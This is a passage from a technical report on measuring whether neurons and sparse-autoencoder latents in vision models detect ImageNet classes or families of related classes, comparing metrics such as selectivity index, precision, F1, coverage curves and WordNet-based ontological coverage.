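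The measures also diverge for the highest-scoring units. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The fc7 neuron with the highest index (0.94) had a precision of 0.11, and the fc6 neuron with the highest index (0.93) had a precision of 0.01. Across all units, the correlation between precision and the selectivity index was 0.38. Maximum informedness had a correlation of about 0.15 with each of them.

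The paper's main example is a neuron in fc6 that seems to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, and its selectivity index is 0.92. By Zhou and colleagues' standard, it is a monarch detector. But those 59 images are only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs, including some that are easy to recognise, do not activate it. Far more monarchs activate the neuron above the threshold that maximises informedness, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold show something else.

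They report the same figure for the unit with the highest informedness (0.91), which also prefers monarchs, but this figure seems slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of non-monarch images exceed the threshold. Since 1,241 of the 721,536 images are monarchs, at most about 98% of the images above the threshold can be something else. The unit is still a very poor detector, and the lowest figure for any unit was 96%.

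No unit met the localist standard. Among units with perfect precision, the highest recall was 0.08, for an fc7 neuron whose preferred class was also monarch butterflies. The researchers concluded that convolutional image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

They reached a similar conclusion about two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors on 100,000 images, 300 of them of buses. No unit had more than 60 buses among its top 100 images. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the labelled units responded to at least 97% of the bus images but also to more than 70% of the other images. The unit whose activations overlapped most with outlined buses had no buses among its top 100 images.

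Gale and colleagues also tested images synthesised to activate a unit as strongly as possible, a popular way of guessing what the unit detects. At least 80% of participants saw a common object in the images for 4.3% of units in conv5, 3.1% in fc6 and 59.3% in the output layer. When participants agreed on an object for a hidden-layer unit, it usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

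These results are strong evidence that none of AlexNet's neurons are near-perfect detectors, and that a high selectivity index doesn't prove a neuron is one. The broader conclusion is less secure, partly because recall with perfect precision is an extremely strict test. In 2019, Gale and colleagues also applied it to AlexNet's output units, each of which is trained to detect one class. Before the final step that converts scores to probabilities, these units averaged only about 5%, and the goldfinch unit, among the most selective, reached 8.4%. A hidden unit that scores 8% could therefore still be a detector.

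Maximising informedness, by contrast, tends to choose a loose threshold that lets in many false alarms, because informedness does not account for how rare the class is. The monarch neuron has 5% recall at a strict threshold and very low precision at a loose one, but there are many thresholds in between.

Gale and colleagues suggest a reasonable standard, which is that at some threshold a unit's hits should outnumber both its misses and its false alarms. Recall and precision are then both above 50%, the same rule used in the earlier example of whales, limousines and quilts. None of their own measures tests this directly. The example unit fails when every response counts, but passes easily when the threshold is 5.

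### Class selectivity by depth

Rafegas and colleagues studied VGG-M, a 2014 network with five convolutional layers of 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 neurons. They found essentially no class selectivity in the shallow layers, although they mention a neuron for digital clocks in the second. In the third layer, about 5% of neurons were "quite class selective" and a few had an index close to 1. The share of selective neurons kept rising with depth. In the fifth layer, more than half of the neurons had an index above 0.6, so at most 40 classes appeared among each one's top 100 images. About 20% of that layer's neurons had fewer than 20 classes.

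This result may be compatible with the AlexNet results, although it sounds much more favourable. A neuron whose top 100 images come from 40 classes could easily have only 10 images from the most common class, which is close to the average precision of 9.6% in AlexNet's conv5. Selectivity also increased with depth in both studies. The studies differ mostly in what counts as selective, since 40 of 1,000 classes is a narrow range but still many more than one.

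Both studies scored neurons in networks that are now more than a decade old, and their numbers shouldn't be applied to other kinds of unit. Later work often tries to create more specific units instead of searching for them among neurons, as with the non-negative features of Wang and colleagues and the SAE latents of Jacquier and colleagues. The SAE latents' average of 38%, mentioned earlier, covers all of a latent's activations, so it isn't directly comparable with AlexNet's 15% among the top 100 images.

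### Testing the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two tests to 18 metrics for judging whether a label describes a unit. Both tests start with a label that fits the unit. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it, and the extra labels test adds it to random images until twice as many have it. Either change makes the label a worse description of the unit, so a good metric's score should fall.

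The researchers ran both tests on idealised units and on real ones from vision and language models, including ImageNet classifiers. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every case. They treat the unit's firing as the ground truth and the label as the prediction, so their "recall" is precision as used so far, and vice versa.

One can make the same two changes to the example unit's limousine labels. The table lists the expected scores beside the published verdicts.

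| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled at random | Result in Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | Not among the 18 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | Fails on extra labels |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Fails on missing labels |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.36 | Passes |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Fails on missing labels |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Borderline |
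| Correlation | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.61 | Passes |

Correlation here is the Pearson correlation between the unit's activations and a label that is 1 for limousines and 0 for everything else. The other metrics that passed were cosine similarity, which is like correlation but does not subtract the means; intersection over union, which always ranks units in the same order as F1; and a version of average precision that uses the label to predict the unit's firing. The average precision in the table instead treats the unit as a classifier, and narrowly failed one theoretical test.

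The selectivity index hardly changes in either case. Oikarinen and colleagues tested its numerator, the difference between the two means, and it failed on missing labels. Dividing by the sum of the means seems to make this worse for a sparse unit, because the ratio stays close to 1 even when $\mu_A$ halves. One of the 18 metrics is a rescaled version of informedness, the average of recall and the share of other images that don't activate the unit, and it also failed on missing labels.

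The researchers attribute most failures to rare concepts. Nearly all the metrics could detect extra labels when a concept was present in more than 10% of the inputs, but ImageNet classes are a hundred times rarer, at 0.1% each. The choice of sample can also cause failures. Correlation passed on a uniform sample of images but failed to detect extra labels when half of the sample came from the images that activate the unit most strongly.

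The results were essentially the same when the researchers used real superclasses instead of random extra labels. This matters because a unit that detects only beagles has as high a precision for "dog" as for "beagle", so precision alone can't show that "dog" is too broad. The problem is milder when comparing only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, since none of them contains another.

Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the metrics on units whose correct label they knew, such as output neurons. They scored each metric on how reliably it ranks correct unit-label pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 scored 0.81, AUROC 0.76, the difference in means 0.70 and precision 0.67. Recall scored 0.80 despite failing one of the earlier tests. Correlation may do better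 than F1 because it uses response strength and needs no threshold.

### Which score answers which question

Precision over all firings is the most direct measure of whether a unit belongs to one class, and it should come with the unit's recall and number of firings. Precision fails the extra labels test, but that doesn't rule it out here, because it measures exclusivity. It misleads when people treat it as evidence that the unit detects the whole class. The monarch neuron shows how large the gap between precision and recall can be.

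The effective number of classes is a better measure than precision of how many classes share a unit. A precision of 0.33 could mean three classes with equal shares or one class plus dozens of stray images, and the effective number distinguishes these cases. It also helps find units to check for a family of related classes, although it can't show whether the classes are related.

To test whether a unit could serve as a detector for a class, we need a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. F1 is the easiest to interpret, provided the threshold is chosen on separate images. Average precision is a good alternative when there is no natural threshold, and correlation is a good one when response strength matters. These three scores also suit class coverage best.

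Precision among the top images measures only whether a unit's strongest responses share a class, which is useful for naming units and choosing example pictures. AUROC measures whether images of a class tend to rank above other images, but on ImageNet a unit with an AUROC of 0.90 can have a precision of 0.07. The selectivity index measures a difference in average response. It is most informative for neurons that respond to many images, and it can be safely compared between studies only if they used the same number of classes and units that fire about equally often.

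## Counting how many classes a set of units covers

The number of classes a set of units covers depends on the units' F1 scores, on whether one unit may cover several classes, and on whether several units may cover one class together.

### Three counting rules

Take four made-up units and four ImageNet classes, one of which is the tench, a freshwater fish. The cells give F1 scores.

| Unit | Tench | Gas pump | French horn | Beagle |
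|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Unit u3 is polysemantic. It fires on 40 of the 50 gas pumps in the validation set, on 35 of the 50 French horns and on nothing else, which gives these two scores. Suppose a detector needs an F1 of at least 0.5.

One way to count is to label each unit with its best class, drop the labels that score below 0.5 and count the distinct labels that remain. Units u1 and u2 both get "tench", u3 gets "gas pump", and u4's label scores below 0.5, so the count is 2. The count leaves out "French horn" because each unit gets only one label.

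Class coverage, as defined earlier, avoids this problem by counting the classes whose best unit passes. The best units for tench, gas pump and French horn all pass, so the count is 3.

A one-to-one match also covers as many classes as possible, but it uses each unit at most once. Since u3 can cover gas pumps or French horns but not both, the count is 2 again.

The label count and the one-to-one count agree here, but they can differ. If we add a unit u5 that scores 0.60 on gas pumps, a one-to-one match can assign u5 to gas pumps and u3 to French horns, which raises the one-to-one count to 3. The label count stays at 2 because u3 and u5 both get the label "gas pump". The label count is never higher than the one-to-one count, which is never higher than the count by class.

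How far the rules can diverge depends on the F1 threshold. If a unit fires on every validation image of $m$ classes and on nothing else, its F1 for each of them is

$$\frac{2 \times 50}{50m + 50} = \frac{2}{m+1} .$$

No unit with a single firing threshold can do better than this on all $m$ classes at once. One unit can therefore cover at most three classes at an F1 threshold of 0.5. At any F1 threshold above 2/3, it can cover only one, and all three rules give the same count.

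The same formula limits how many classes a small set of units can cover. At a threshold of 0.5, a layer with 32 experts can cover at most 96 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and at most 32 if each class needs its own expert.

Counting by class is the best default because it directly measures whether each class has a detector. The one-to-one count is more useful for editing, since changing u3 to affect gas pumps would probably affect French horns too. The label count is a poor measure of coverage because it ignores every class except a unit's best one.

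The names of these rules vary between papers. Klotz and colleagues use "one-to-one matching" for picking the best latent for each concept, but they let several concepts share a latent. In this report's terms, that is counting by class.

### A curve instead of one threshold

The choice of 0.5 is a convention, and the count can change a lot with small changes to it. For the original four units, the three rules give these counts:

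| F1 threshold | Distinct labels | Best unit per class | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean best F1 is an alternative that needs no coverage threshold. It averages the F1 score of each class's best unit over all classes, which here gives (0.90 + 0.64 + 0.56 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.60.

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used this average as a "coverage" score for SAEs trained on language models that play board games. Their concepts were properties of the board, such as whether a particular square holds a certain piece. They took the F1 of the best latent for each property, then averaged over properties. Board games are a useful test case because the moves played so far determine the state of the board, so the labels should be free of the mistakes that ImageNet's labels may contain.

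The mean doesn't show how the scores are distributed across classes. Suppose set A has a best F1 of 0.55 for every class, while set B has 0.90 for 600 classes and 0.10 for the other 400. Their means are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces A's coverage from 100% of the classes to none, but B's stays at 60%. Reporting coverage at only one threshold can therefore make either set look much better than the other.

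It's therefore better to plot class coverage against the threshold, from 0 to 1. The curve shows the count at every threshold, and the area under it equals the mean best F1:

$$\int_0^1 \text{coverage}(\tau)\, d\tau = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_u F_1(u,c) .$$

For the four made-up units, coverage is 100% up to a threshold of 0.30, 75% up to 0.56, 50% up to 0.64 and 25% up to 0.90, so the area under the curve is 0.60. The curve is least reliable at low thresholds, because low scores are the easiest to reach by chance.

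### Unique detectors and rotated units

The label count is the oldest of the three rules. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used it in *Network Dissection* to compare the convolutional networks of the time. Their concepts were objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours rather than ImageNet's classes, and most of the images came with outlines showing where each concept appeared.

For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all image locations. They then enlarged the unit's response grid to the size of the outlines and marked every location above that level. The unit's score for a concept was the intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both the marked and outlined regions divided by the area inside at least one of them, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that IoU exceeded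 0.04. A layer's number of "unique detectors" was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

An IoU of 0.04 is a very low threshold. It corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08, while an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33. The threshold is low partly because of the 0.5% rule. If a concept covers 5% of the image area, a unit that marks only 0.5% of that area can reach an IoU of at most 0.10, even if it never fires outside the concept. Still, a unit that counts as a "detector" by this threshold may be far too weak to pick out images of a class, as Gale and colleagues found with the units labelled as bus detectors.

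Bau and colleagues report that using other IoU thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons, although sets A and B show that rankings aren't always stable. Bau and colleagues also acknowledge that one unit may detect several concepts, but their count uses only each unit's top label. For example, one GoogLeNet unit responded to both horses and dogs, so at most one of them can be counted for that unit.

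Their best-known experiment tested whether individual units are more interpretable than arbitrary directions in activation space. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to the output $f(x)$ of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of the original 256. The rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it by multiplying by $Q^{\top}$, which leaves the predictions unchanged. But the rotated units had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the count fell gradually as the rotation increased.

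So a layer's coverage depends on how one divides it into units as well as on what information it contains. This weakens any claim that low coverage among neurons means the network doesn't represent a class.

Bau and colleagues also tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, which produced many more unique detectors, but further increases to 1,024 and 2,048 units added few. They suggest that this might reflect a limit on how well AlexNet can separate concepts, or on how many separate concepts help with recognising scenes.

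### Covering a class with several units

All the rules so far require a single unit to detect a class. This is too strict if an SAE has split the class among several latents. Klotz and colleagues developed a method called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit to find a small set of latents that detects a concept together. It treats each latent as either on or off for each image and builds the set one latent at a time:

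1. Score every latent against the class's images that the set does not yet cover, and pick the latent with the highest score.
2. Remove the images on which this latent fires from the uncovered images.
3. Combine the latent with the set by a logical OR, so that the set fires on an image whenever at least one of its latents does.
4. Calculate the set's F1 on the whole class. If it hasn't risen, discard the latest latent and stop. Otherwise keep the latent and return to step 1, up to a maximum of $k$ latents.

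The score in step 1 is usually not F1 but a version that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\times \text{hits}}{\text{firings} + \beta^2 \times \text{images to be covered}} .$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1. Klotz and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$, because later latents can cover images that earlier ones missed but cannot remove false positives.

Suppose three latents each fire on some of the 50 quilt images in the validation set. Latent a responds to one style of quilt and latent b to another, so they never fire on the same image. Latent c responds to bedding in general. It misses two quilt images, both of which activate b. Latents b and c also fire on some images of other classes, but never on the same ones.

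| Latent | Quilts | Other images | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| b | 20 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| c | 48 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the method picks a, which leaves 25 quilts uncovered. On those, b scores 0.80 and c only 0.31, so it picks b. The set now fires on 45 quilts and 5 other images, and its F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.90. Including c would cover the last five quilts but add 40 false positives, lowering the F1 to 0.69, so the method discards c and stops.

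With $\beta = 1$, the method would start with c, which has the highest F1, leaving only two quilts uncovered. Adding b would cover those two but also add five false alarms, which would lower the F1, so the method would stop at 0.70. Klotz and colleagues observed the same pattern in real SAEs, where $\beta = 1$ did well with one latent but stopped improving sooner than lower values did.

The OR in step 3 is essential. The paper's formula for the overall matching score has a logical AND, which seems to be a mistake. With an AND, the set of a and b would never fire on a quilt, so its F1 would be zero.

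An OR also doesn't work for every kind of split. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" concept that an SAE splits into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A bird with a striped belly activates both, but a bird with striped wings and a plain belly may too, and many other birds activate one of them. Joining the two latents with an OR therefore increases false alarms. An AND or a weighted sum with a threshold would work better.

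In their experiments, sets of up to three latents matched human annotations better than single latents did, across four types of SAE and two datasets. They also ran the method with a limit of 20 latents on 312 annotated attributes of birds, such as bill shape and leg colour. Half of the attributes needed five latents or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. The researchers suggest that the SAE hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

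A low limit matters even more on ImageNet, where each class has only 50 validation images. Suppose 17 latents each fire on a different quilt image and on nothing else. Together they have an F1 of 0.51, so "quilt" would count as covered at a threshold of 0.5, although there is no evidence that any of them detects quilts in general. Three such latents would reach only 0.11. Choosing the set on training images also guards against counting a class as covered in this way.

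### One unit or five on ImageNet

*Beyond SAEs* compares dictionaries using sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can do with only a few units, in this case the best one or five latents for each class. The researchers divided each latent's activations by its average nonzero activation, so that latents with large responses had no advantage. For each class, they then ranked the latents by the difference between their mean activation on the class's training images and their mean activation on other training images.

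The researchers ranked the validation images by the activation of the single best latent. To combine five latents, they trained a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each latent and adds up the weighted activations. Unlike an OR, a weighted sum can require several latents to be active together, and it can count a latent as evidence against the class.

The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the 1,000 classes. A random ranking would score about 0.001. The table gives results for SAEs with 12,288 latents, of which about 128 are active at a time.

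| Type of SAE | CLIP, 1 latent | CLIP, 5 latents | DINOv2, 1 latent | DINOv2, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| BatchTopK | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Matryoshka | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| MP-SAE | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| iSAE | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

BatchTopK applies the top-k rule to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. MP-SAE selects its active latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones did not.

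The iSAE allows negative activations, which may explain its low single-latent scores. The single-latent test used the absolute value of the activation, so a latent that is strongly positive for one class and strongly negative for another would seem to respond to both. The logistic regression used the signed activations and could separate the two classes.

These averages don't show how many classes have a good detector. If the mean is 0.31, the share of classes that score at least 0.5 could be anything from 0% to 62%. A coverage curve would show the actual share.

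The scores give some evidence that SAEs don't typically divide each class evenly among five clean latents. With such a split, the best latent would fire on a fifth of the class's images and score about 0.20, while all five together would score close to 1. For the TopK SAE on CLIP, using five latents instead of one raises the score only from 0.31 to 0.34, so the best latent alone reaches about 90% of the five-latent score. On DINOv2 the figure is about 80%.

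The main reason that single units fall short therefore can't be that classes are split cleanly across a handful of latents. Most of the missing information may be spread thinly over many more latents, or the best latents may respond to several related classes, in which case adding similar latents wouldn't help much. The selection method could also be partly responsible, because it picks the five latents separately and may choose several that fire on the same images. Matching pursuit avoids this by scoring each new latent only on images that the earlier ones don't cover.

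Using more latents didn't reliably help either. For TopK on CLIP, quadrupling the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents raised the single-latent score from 0.28 to 0.31, but the five-latent score fell from 0.36 to 0.34. MP-SAE improved much more, from 0.28 to 0.42 with one latent. (The number of active latents also quadrupled, from about 32 to 128, so dictionary size may not be the cause.)

The average scores barely varied across three training runs, with standard deviations that round to zero, but the latents themselves differed. When the researchers paired latents from different runs of the same TopK SAE on CLIP, their decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.56, where 1 means identical. A coverage figure can therefore be reproducible even if the units behind it aren't. Anyone who plans to edit the unit for a class should check whether another training run finds a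 similar one.

### How the type of SAE changes the count

*Beyond SAEs* also introduces ConSDL, a method that drops the SAE's encoder and optimises the activations for each input. In a small ConSDL dictionary, one unit stood for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times larger had six units with similar directions that responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. The ReLU and TopK SAEs had almost exactly the same retriever unit at both sizes.

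The images that activate the six ConSDL units overlap only partly, so the units aren't just copies. Whether there is one retriever detector or six depends on the method and the dictionary size, and neither count seems more correct. Having more units per class doesn't necessarily make single units worse. Averaged over ImageNet and five other datasets, the large ConSDL dictionary had the best single-unit score on CLIP, 0.52 compared with 0.46 for TopK.

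*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason why SAEs differ in what they find. It argues that for a latent to respond to only one concept, the region of activation space where the latent is active has to match the shape of the region the concept occupies, and the encoder limits which shapes are possible.

In an SAE with a ReLU encoder, a latent is active wherever $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can be active on all images of a class and no others only if a flat boundary separates that class from the rest. This is a stricter condition than correct classification, which only requires the right class to have the highest score on each image. A classifier can therefore identify a class that no single flat boundary separates from the other 999.

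A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latents active, which produces more flexible regions. These regions can separate concepts that point in different directions even where a flat boundary can't. But every input gets the same number of active latents. Hindupur and colleagues argue that this works badly if some concepts vary along one dimension and others along many, because the higher-dimensional concepts need more latents. ReLU encoders don't have this problem because their number of active latents can vary.

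They designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both difficulties and report that it identifies concepts the other types miss. If they're right, a class without a detector in one SAE may have one in another SAE trained on the same layer, so an uncovered class is weak evidence that the network itself lacks a clear representation of it.

### Rebuilding a class direction from latents

Coverage measures whether a unit's firing picks out a class. A related question is how many latents it takes to change a model's output from one class to another. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this in LLaVA-Next, a later version of LLaVA.

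The first step was to check that a layer of the language model contained class information. A linear classifier trained on the layer's activations, averaged over all image positions, recognised ImageNet's 1,000 classes about as well as classifiers trained on the outputs of dedicated image models.

They then picked 50 random pairs of classes and, for each pair, subtracted the first class's mean activation from the second's to get a "steering vector". Adding this vector at every image position made the model describe a picture of the first class as if it showed the second, though the description kept some of the original scene. For example, when they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described an outdoor picnic.

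To see how many latents such a direction involves, they tried to rebuild it from the decoder directions of an SAE with about 32,000 latents. An optimiser adjusted the latents' weights to make the rebuilt vector point the same way as the original, with a penalty on the number of latents used. Another language model rated how far the steered answers had moved towards the target class and how coherent they were. Twenty latents reproduced most of the original vector's effect, and the procedure worked less well with neurons.

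Twenty out of 32,000 latents is a small share, and Rajaram and colleagues take the result as evidence that the SAE represents ImageNet's classes well. Twenty is still far more than one latent per class, but it is not an estimate of how many latents are needed to detect a class. Each direction is the difference between two classes, so some of the 20 latents may remove the old class rather than add the new one. A class mean also includes whatever tends to appear alongside the object, such as water around a boat. Because the mean is taken over many photographs, it can involve many latents even if only a few are active at any one position (about five on average in these SAEs).

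This and the sparse probing results make one unit per class a poor general model of how SAEs represent ImageNet. More likely, a typical class has one latent that carries much of the signal available from a few latents, plus many others that respond to its parts, its surroundings or closely related classes. Reporting separate coverage curves for single units and for sets of up to three or five would show how far this holds for a particular SAE. If the two curves nearly coincide, allowing more units per class won't fix low coverage, and the next step is to check whether the best units respond to groups of related classes.

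## Crediting units that respond to a family of related classes

A unit that fires on every killer whale and every grey whale in the validation set, and on nothing else, has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67 for each class. A unit that fires only on every grey whale and every quilt gets the same scores for its two classes. Precision, F1 and the effective number of classes depend on how a unit's firings are spread over classes, but not on which classes those are. The first unit is a perfect whale detector, because ImageNet has no other whale classes, while the second is polysemantic.

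The penalty is much worse for large families. The perfect dog detector described earlier has an F1 of 2/121, or 0.017, for each of the 120 breeds. To give such units credit, we need a grouping that joins related classes, such as beagles and pugs, without also joining unrelated ones, such as whales and quilts.

### WordNet and ontological coverage

WordNet, the source of ImageNet's classes, already groups them in a hierarchy. Each node, called a synset, is a set of words with a shared meaning. A synset's more general parents are its hypernyms, and its more specific children are its hyponyms. The path up from "killer whale" runs through "dolphin", "toothed whale", "whale", "cetacean" and "aquatic mammal", and eventually reaches "entity" at the top. Every synset above the 1,000 classes defines a family of all the ImageNet classes below it.

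Olson and colleagues use these families to score a unit. Let $C_u$ be the set of classes to which unit $u$ responds, and $L(h)$ the set of ImageNet classes under synset $h$. Then

$$h_u = \arg\min_{h:\, C_u \subseteq L(h)} |L(h)|, \qquad \text{height} = \frac{1}{|C_u|}\sum_{c \in C_u} \mathrm{dist}(c, h_u), \qquad \text{ontological coverage} = \frac{|C_u|}{|L(h_u)|} .$$

The first formula gives the lowest common hypernym, the synset with the fewest ImageNet classes that still contains all of the unit's classes. Height is the average number of steps from those classes up to the hypernym. For the whale unit, this hypernym is "whale", which is three steps above "killer whale" and two above "grey whale", so the height is 2.5. Both ImageNet classes under "whale" activate the unit, so its ontological coverage is 2/2, or 1.

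(The formula doesn't settle ties. "Cetacean" contains the same two ImageNet classes as "whale", and choosing it would raise the height to 3.5 without changing the coverage.)

| Classes the unit responds to | Lowest common hypernym | Classes under it | Ontological coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer whale | Killer whale | 1 | 1.00 |
| Killer whale, grey whale | Whale | 2 | 1.00 |
| Both whales, sea lion | Aquatic mammal | 4 | 0.75 |
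| Both whales, great white shark | Vertebrate | Over 300 | About 0.01 |
| Both whales, quilt | Whole | Over 900 | About 0.003 |
| All 1,000 classes | Entity | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Adding quilts moves the lowest common hypernym up to "whole", a synset that includes both animals and manufactured objects, and the coverage falls almost to zero. An unrelated class enlarges the family instead of counting as a false alarm. In effect, ontological coverage measures recall over a family of classes that is chosen so that precision is always perfect.

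Another problem, shown in the last row, is that a unit that responds to everything gets the same perfect score as the whale unit. Height distinguishes them, since "entity" is many steps above most classes. A height of zero identifies a unit with only one class. Olson and colleagues recommend reading the two measures together for this sort of reason.

The score also depends heavily on the rule for putting a class on the list. The made-up whale unit from the discussion of firing rules had two, four or 164 classes on its list, depending on the rule. Its coverage is 1 with only the two whales, about 0.01 with sharks and sea lions added, and probably about 0.17 with all 164 classes. So the longest and messiest list scores better than the list of four sea animals.

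### High-coverage latents in DINOv2

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper on the DINOv2 experiment, report that the 40 SAEs, one per layer, were ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty and 12,288 latents each, and that the scores came from validation images. The main paper gives these counts over all 40 layers:

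| Type of unit | Number of units | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

SAE latents exceed 0.75 about a hundred times as often as random vectors do. None of the original dimensions exceeds 0.75, but about 74 would if they did so at the same rate as the latents. The absence therefore isn't explained by there being fewer original dimensions than latents.

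The SAE's advantage seems real, but only 0.12% of its latents score above 0.75. It's also unclear how many of the 593 latents represent families of classes, because Olson and colleagues don't say whether the table includes single-class latents, which score 1 automatically.

The results for individual layers are more informative here. At layer 24, most latents responded either to one class or to many dissimilar ones. The number of latents with high coverage rose in later layers, and layer 36, the last one for which the papers show the distribution, had 90 latents that responded to several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1. Their families included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. That is clear evidence of family units, although 90 is still under 1% of the layer's latents. (The workshop paper's discussion says that early layers align better with the hierarchy,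 but its results show the opposite.)

Neither paper says what rule decides when a latent "activates on" a class. The reported numbers seem to rule out the loosest rule, which requires only one image with a response above zero. Many of DINOv2's original dimensions are probably positive on at least one image of every class, so that rule would give them a coverage of 1. The table has no dimension with a coverage of 1, unless the researchers left out units that respond to everything. The rule could otherwise be almost anything, and the whale and shark example shows how much the choice matters.

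Coverage also penalizes units that respond to only a small part of a large family, even when the classes they respond to are closely related. One latent at layer 24 responded to seven species of bird and to nothing else, but its coverage was only 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has about 59 bird classes. A latent that responds to both whale classes gets full coverage with only two.

The researchers note that they studied only one vision model and one hierarchy, and that WordNet isn't necessarily the best taxonomy of visual concepts. They add that SAEs can produce redundant latents or artefacts of the sparsity penalty, and that the two measures may miss some of the ways a model represents a taxonomy.

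### Choosing the best-fitting family

A natural way to make the score less fragile is to calculate the unit's F1 for every synset and keep the highest. If $s$ is the number of classes under a synset, each with 50 validation images, then

$$F_1(u,h) = \frac{2 \times \text{firings on classes under } h}{\text{all firings} + 50s} .$$

The whale unit scores 1.00 for "whale". If it also fires on one stray quilt image, it scores 0.995, while its ontological coverage could fall to 0.003. The unit for grey whales and quilts scores at most 0.67, which it gets for either class alone. This method therefore separates the two units, which single-class scores could not do. The made-up unit with 280 firings scores 0.48 for "whale" and 0.29 for "killer whale". If only its 100 strongest responses count, the scores rise to 0.86 and 0.61.

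This approach needs only a threshold for when a unit fires on an image, not a rule for when it responds to a class. F1 also detects labels that are too broad, as Oikarinen and colleagues' test with superclasses showed.

F1 favours very large families, though. A unit that fires on every image scores $2q/(1+q)$ for a family that makes up a share $q$ of the images. Its F1 is 1 for "entity" and about 0.57 for "animal", because animals make up about 40% of the classes. To correct for this, one can subtract $2q/(1+q)$ from the unit's F1, or limit the search to families below a certain size. One should choose the best synset on images separate from those used to score it, as when choosing the best unit for a class.

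The seven-bird latent still scores low under the best F1. Its F1 for "bird" is 0.21 even if it fires on every image of its seven classes. Its precision for "bird" is 100%, however, so reporting precision and recall for the family separately would show that the latent responds only to birds but misses most kinds of bird.

### Weighting classes by their distance

A third method doesn't choose a family at all. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, wanted a score that would rate a neuron for several kinds of dog above one for both cats and dogs, which entropy alone can't do. They took the 1% of validation images that activate a neuron most (500 images) and calculated the share $p_i$ that belongs to each class $i$. The score is

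$$LC = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between two classes in the WordNet tree and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the credit for related classes fades. If we draw two of the neuron's top images at random, LC is the average credit for the pair. Two images of the same class get 1, and images of distant classes get almost nothing.

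To check the score, the researchers gave five volunteers 2,000 random pairs of neurons from the classifier VGG-16. The volunteers saw nine top images for each neuron and chose the neuron that more consistently represented a higher-level concept. The score agreed with their choices in 84% to 89% of cases. In one pair, a neuron for birds scored 0.17 and a neuron for yellow objects scored 0.05.

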